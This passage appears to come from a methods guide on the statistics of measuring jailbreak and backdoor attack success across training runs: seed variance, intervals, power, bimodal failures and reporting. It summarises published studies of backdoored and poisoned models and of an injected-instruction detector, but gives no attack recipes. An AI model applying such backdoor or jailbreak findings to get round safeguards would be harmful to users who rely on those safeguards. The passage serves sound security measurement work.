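σ²(run)/R + σ²(post)/(R·P) + σ²(resp)/(R·P·N)

where σ(run) is the standard deviation between base models, σ(post) the standard deviation between post-training seeds on one base model, and σ(resp) the standard deviation of a single response's outcome. For a model without post-training, the middle term drops out. Collecting more responses or using more prompts shrinks only the last term.

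In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, the standard deviations were 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds, and sampling added 0.15. With those values, the formula gives:

| Design | Finished models | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, one post-training seed | 1 | 3.4 |
| The same model with ten times as many responses | 1 | 3.4 |
| One base model, ten post-training seeds | 10 | 2.8 |
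| Three base models, one post-training seed each | 3 | 2.0 |
| Ten base models, one post-training seed each | 10 | 1.1 |

Three finished models from separate pretraining runs give a better estimate than ten from one run. Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, though, so it can still be worth using several seeds per base model. If a base model costs C and a post-training run costs c, the best number of post-training seeds for a fixed budget is

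P = (σ(post)/σ(run)) · √(C/c)

If pretraining costs 16 times as much as post-training, that is about three seeds per base model.

Experimenters usually give every model the same prompts. If the claim extends to other prompts of the same kind, the variance has one more term, σ²(prompt)/n, where σ(prompt) is the standard deviation, across prompts, of each prompt's average success rate and n is the number of prompts. More training runs don't reduce this term. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) therefore distinguishes the result on one particular test set from the result on the population it came from. It adds that resampling the items can't show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark, and that measuring this requires several benchmarks.

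### A worked example

In an invented experiment, a laboratory pretrains and post-trains a small language model five times with different seeds and tries the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts on each model. The success rates are 62%, 71%, 55%, 68% and 64%. The mean is 64% and the standard deviation s is 6.1 points. The 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s/√R = 64 ± 2.776 · 6.1/√5 = 64 ± 7.6 points

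The factor t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

A laboratory with a single model would probably calculate its interval from the prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a success rate of 64%, that gives ±3.0 points. For three of the five models, an interval calculated this way wouldn't contain 64%. With 10,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to ±0.9 points, and if the success rates stayed the same, four of the five intervals wouldn't contain 64%.

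The ±7.6 doesn't need a separate term for prompt-level error, because the spread between the five measured rates already includes the noise in measuring each one. Subtracting that noise using the usual formula, p(1 − p)/n, is also risky because the formula can overestimate it. If the same 640 prompts worked on every model, the success rates wouldn't vary, but the formula would still give a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Knopov and Shvai found real collections of models in which the formula gave more variance than the runs showed.

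The interval describes the mean, so it is too narrow as a forecast for the next model. For one new run, the 95% range is

64 ± 2.776 · 6.1 · √(1 + 1/5) = 64 ± 18.6 points

or about 45% to 83%. This is the more useful range for a company that plans to retrain its model once and deploy the result. It assumes that the success rates are roughly normally distributed, which five runs can't establish.

The first few repeats help the most. With a standard deviation of 6.1 points, the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean would be:

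| Runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width (points) | 55 | 15 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

A confidence interval from two runs is nearly useless. Three runs can show that an attack works well, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

### Comparing two attacks

Backdoor attacks change the training itself, so each attack needs its own trained models. Suppose the success rates of two such attacks both have a standard deviation of s between runs, and the true difference between their means is Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the normal approximation gives

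runs per attack = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/Δ²

With the spread from the example and a difference of 5 points, this is 2 · 7.84 · 37.5/25 = 23.5, which rounds up to 24 runs per attack. Using the t distribution adds about one more run per attack. With five runs per attack, the true difference would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection.

The estimate of 24 runs is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from five runs. Its 95% interval is 3.7 to 17.6 points, so the required number of runs could be from 9 to 195. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Knopov and Shvai found that experiments were less often too small when sized with an upper confidence bound for the variance instead of the pilot's estimate. In the example, an 80% upper bound raises the requirement from 24 runs to 58.

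Comparisons can require far fewer training runs when both attacks can target the same trained models, as with jailbreaks, adversarial examples and membership inference. Suppose a second jailbreak method succeeds on 58%, 65%, 52%, 62% and 61% of prompts on the five models above. The first method leads by 4, 6, 3, 6 and 3 points, a mean of 4.4 points with a 95% interval of ±1.9. If the two sets of rates came from separate models, the interval would be ±8.2 and the experiment would be inconclusive.

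Pairing two attacks on the same models helps only if the models that are easy for one attack are also easy for the other. That isn't guaranteed, since a new pretraining run reversed about a quarter of the 10- to 20-point leads between jailbreak templates. The experimenter should calculate the interval from the difference between the attacks on each model, which shows how much the pairing helped.

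Five pairs can also be too few for some tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a permutation test, which computes how often randomly switching the signs of the differences would give a total at least as large. Five differences have 32 combinations of signs, so even if one attack does better in every pair, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs, the smallest is 2/64, or about 0.03.

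Testing many attacks makes false discoveries likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies it within seven groups of comparisons and again over all 290.

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two attacks are equally strong. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then claiming equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. They reanalyzed a comparison of two training methods whose AUC scores for detecting unfamiliar images differed by at most 0.006. With two runs per method, the experiment had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within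 0.01. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. In the invented example, showing that two equally strong backdoor attacks differ by less than 5 points would take about 26 runs per attack.

### When matched seeds help

Attacks or defenses that change training can't be compared on the same trained model, but their training runs can be paired by seed. If the success rates of the two models in each pair have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. When models are trained from random weights, ρ is probably close to zero, so the experiment still needs about 24 pairs.

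Sharing a trained base model within each pair can help more. In the jailbreak study, differences between pretraining runs accounted for 62% of the variance between models trained on the same data. If a defense added in post-training left those differences unchanged, ρ would be 0.62, and the required number of pairs would fall from 24 to about 11, including the allowance for the t distribution. Each pair needs its own base model, because if every pair starts from the same one, the result applies only to that model.

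*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) shows the limits of a small matched design. It trained an object detector in seven settings with the same four seeds and calculated differences within each seed. Its intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the four runs with replacement. The paper warns against reading them as ordinary significance tests. This warning is justified because such intervals are only about half as wide as t-intervals from the same four runs. The paper also plots the individual seeds, so readers can see whether an average depends on one unusual run.

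### Results that an average hides

A mean and standard deviation can describe a model that the training recipe almost never produces. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to detect false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required score, several of them close to random guessing. The mean lay between the two groups, where there were almost no runs.

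*Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for a backdoor. The attacker alters a distilled dataset, a tiny synthetic dataset meant to replace a large one in training. The researchers ran each experiment with ten seeds, and in many settings the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. But for AlexNet, an older image classifier, one result was 41.41% ± 41.24, and another was 70.29% ± 45.39. The second fits seven runs at 100% and three near 1%. If the researchers divided by ten when calculating the standard deviation, few other combinations fit, because the largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 45.7. Reporting that the backdoor worked in seven runs out of ten would describe this result better than the mean and standard deviation do.

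When outcomes fall into two groups, the useful figure is how often a run lands in the bad one. Choi and colleagues suggest setting a required score and a tolerable failure rate, then counting the runs that miss the score. For a security experiment, a failure could be a model on which the attack succeeds more than 20% of the time. If none of R runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

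1 − 0.05^(1/R)

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45% for five runs, 13% for 22 and 5% for 59. Across 2,124 fine-tuning runs, Choi and colleagues found that people who judge recipes by their mean or median would often approve ones that fail more often than the stated tolerance. The failure rate also depends on the data. One recipe never failed on one task but failed in most runs on a related task.

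A report should include the worst run because it matters to a defender, but another run could be worse. After R runs of the same training recipe, the next run has a 1/(R + 1) chance of being worse than all of them, which is one in six after five runs.

If anyone will reuse individual results, such as a list of working prompts or exposed patients, the report also needs to show how consistent the outcome for each input was across runs. A simple way is to count the inputs on which the attack succeeded in every run, in only some runs, and in none.

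Rankings need a separate check, because a measurement can vary little between seeds and still rank attacks unreliably. Tajalli and colleagues used five seeds to measure the traces that four backdoor attacks left in a network. One measurement, which compares the network's internal responses to clean and triggered pictures, typically varied by only 1.4% between seeds. But the average correlation between the seeds' attack rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.33, because three attacks had nearly equal values. Another measurement varied by 6.9% but ranked the attacks in the same order for every seed.

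### Fixing the noise or repeating the run

Debugging, replaying a particular model or preparing an audit requires holding the noise fixed, but estimating a recipe's success rate requires repeating the training with new seeds.

An experimenter can combine deterministic mode with repeated runs, but deterministic mode uses time that could go to more runs. If it makes training take f times as long, the same compute budget covers 1/f as many runs, and the standard error grows by a factor of √f. A 12% slowdown raises the error by 6%, and being able to regenerate any unusual model is worth that small increase. If training takes twice as long, the error rises by 41%, and it is usually better to leave the mode off and save every model's weights.

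*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes full determinism on GPUs as often impractical and recommends planning for variation across seeds instead. That is a sensible default for measuring attacks, although PyTorch's current settings make determinism on one machine easier than the paper suggests. Changing the seed between runs is worthwhile even without deterministic mode, because repeating one seed leaves out seed noise, which can be the larger source of variation when training is short or starts from a pretrained model.

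### When retraining costs too much

An experimenter can estimate the spread from many small runs and train only one or two large models, but has to assume that the spread is similar at both sizes. Jailbreak results differed more between pretraining runs at 150 and 300 million parameters than at 1 billion, so an estimate from small models might overstate the spread for larger ones. The spread for backdoors is harder to predict from small models, because the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs can change with model size.

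Fine-tuning one base model several times takes much less compute than pretraining. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from apparently unrelated data, using five fine-tuning seeds per condition and reporting 95% t-intervals. About 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and evaluation took 518 GPU-hours on consumer GPUs, or less than half a GPU-hour each. The seeds changed the initial values of the added parameters and the order of the data, while the teacher's dataset and the base model stayed the same. The intervals therefore don't measure how much the results would vary with a new dataset from the same teacher.

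Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more depends on the measurement. Chang and colleagues cite research on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected task predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did, while measures of social bias shifted with the pretraining seed. For jailbreaks, pretraining mattered more. An experimenter who plans to vary only the fine-tuning seed to save compute should first look for evidence on which stage matters more for the kind of attack being studied.

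Researchers can avoid pretraining by using released collections of models. MultiBERTs contains 25 versions of BERT from separate pretraining runs, and the Model Zoos contain groups of up to a thousand small networks. Both are useful for testing attacks on classifiers, but neither includes models trained to refuse harmful requests. For jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues have released their post-trained models at all three sizes, with the judge's labels for every prompt. A researcher could use these models to test a new jailbreak on several pretraining runs without training anything.

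If only one training run is feasible, a paper can make a narrower claim. One trained model is enough to show that an attack is possible, and the result can be reported as "this attack succeeded on 55% of prompts against the model we trained." Writing "this attack achieves 55% success" suggests that the rate is a property of the attack, which one run can't establish.

### What papers and venues do

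*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model add hidden promotion to both its pictures and its text. The backdoor worked in 55% of generations on one model, and a version that only poisons the training data worked in 63.1% on another. The researchers tested 1,000 prompts or image-text pairs but gave no error bars across training runs, because repeating every experiment would have cost too much. They argue that the large test set gives a stable signal and that the attack worked across several models and scenarios. However, the test set supports the figures only for the models they trained. Success across different models is better evidence that the backdoor wasn't a lucky run, but it doesn't show how much either rate would change with retraining.

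In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small classifier to remove hidden instructions from text before a language model reads it. They used four training seeds for the main version and three for each variant, averaged the results over the test suites within each seed, and calculated t-intervals from those averages. This correctly treats the training run as the unit of analysis. Repeated runs were practical because only the small classifier needed training.

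Repeating only some of the experiments, as Tajalli and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise, and it showed that the WaNet backdoor was unstable. But they did not repeat Adap-Patch, whose single-run results had looked the most erratic. Attacks with middling or puzzling success rates should get extra runs first. The paper's suggested reporting template includes the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success, but not the number of training runs.

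Large models get fewer repeats. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used three to five seeds per size for its smaller controlled models, with up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three at 163 and 431 million. Documentation for released models rarely mentions repeats. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (public descriptions) of 300 fine-tuned language models. Only three reported results from more than one training run, and none gave a failure rate. In a random sample of 200, 56% listed a fixed seed, usually 42. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, so repeating the training would probably give a somewhat worse result.

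The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist, which Braun and colleagues include with their paper. One item is whether the paper reports error bars or similar information for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors should state which sources of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a success rate above 100%. The guidance lists initialization and whole runs as possible sources of variation but doesn't require either, so a paper could answer "Yes" with error bars that cover only the test prompts. Braun and colleagues answered "No" and explained why, which is more informative than such a "Yes".

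### A reporting checklist

A report on attack success should state:

- whether the claim is about one model, a training recipe or a comparison of attacks
- how many runs the experimenters trained, why they chose that number, and how many they discarded
- what changed between runs, including the initial weights, data order, poisoned examples and GPU noise
- whether deterministic mode was on, with the software versions and the type and number of GPUs
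- how many inputs and responses they tested, and how accurate the judge was
- the success rate of every run, including the worst
- the mean and its interval, and whether the interval covers new training runs, new inputs or both
- how many runs crossed any limit set in advance
- how far the runs agreed on individual inputs, and on the ranking if there were several attacks
- how much the result changed when they repeated the attack on one saved model
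- how they chose the model they released or attacked, if there were several

For the invented example, the statement could read:

> We pretrained and post-trained five models with the same code and data, using seeds 1 to 5 to set the initial weights and the data order in both stages. Every run used eight H100 GPUs, PyTorch 2.14 and deterministic mode, and we discarded none. We could not afford more than five runs. Each model answered the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts once, at temperature 0. The judge's labels matched ours on 94% of the 300 responses we labeled by hand. The attack succeeded on 62%, 71%, 55%, 68% and 64% of prompts, with a mean of 64% (95% t-interval over training runs: 56% to 72%). A further run could plausibly fall between 45% and 83%. The attack succeeded against all five models on 410 prompts, against some on 480, and against none on 110. Repeating the attack on the saved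 model from seed 1 changed its success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. These results apply to models trained with this recipe and to these prompts. Five runs are too few to rule out an occasional model that is much more vulnerable.
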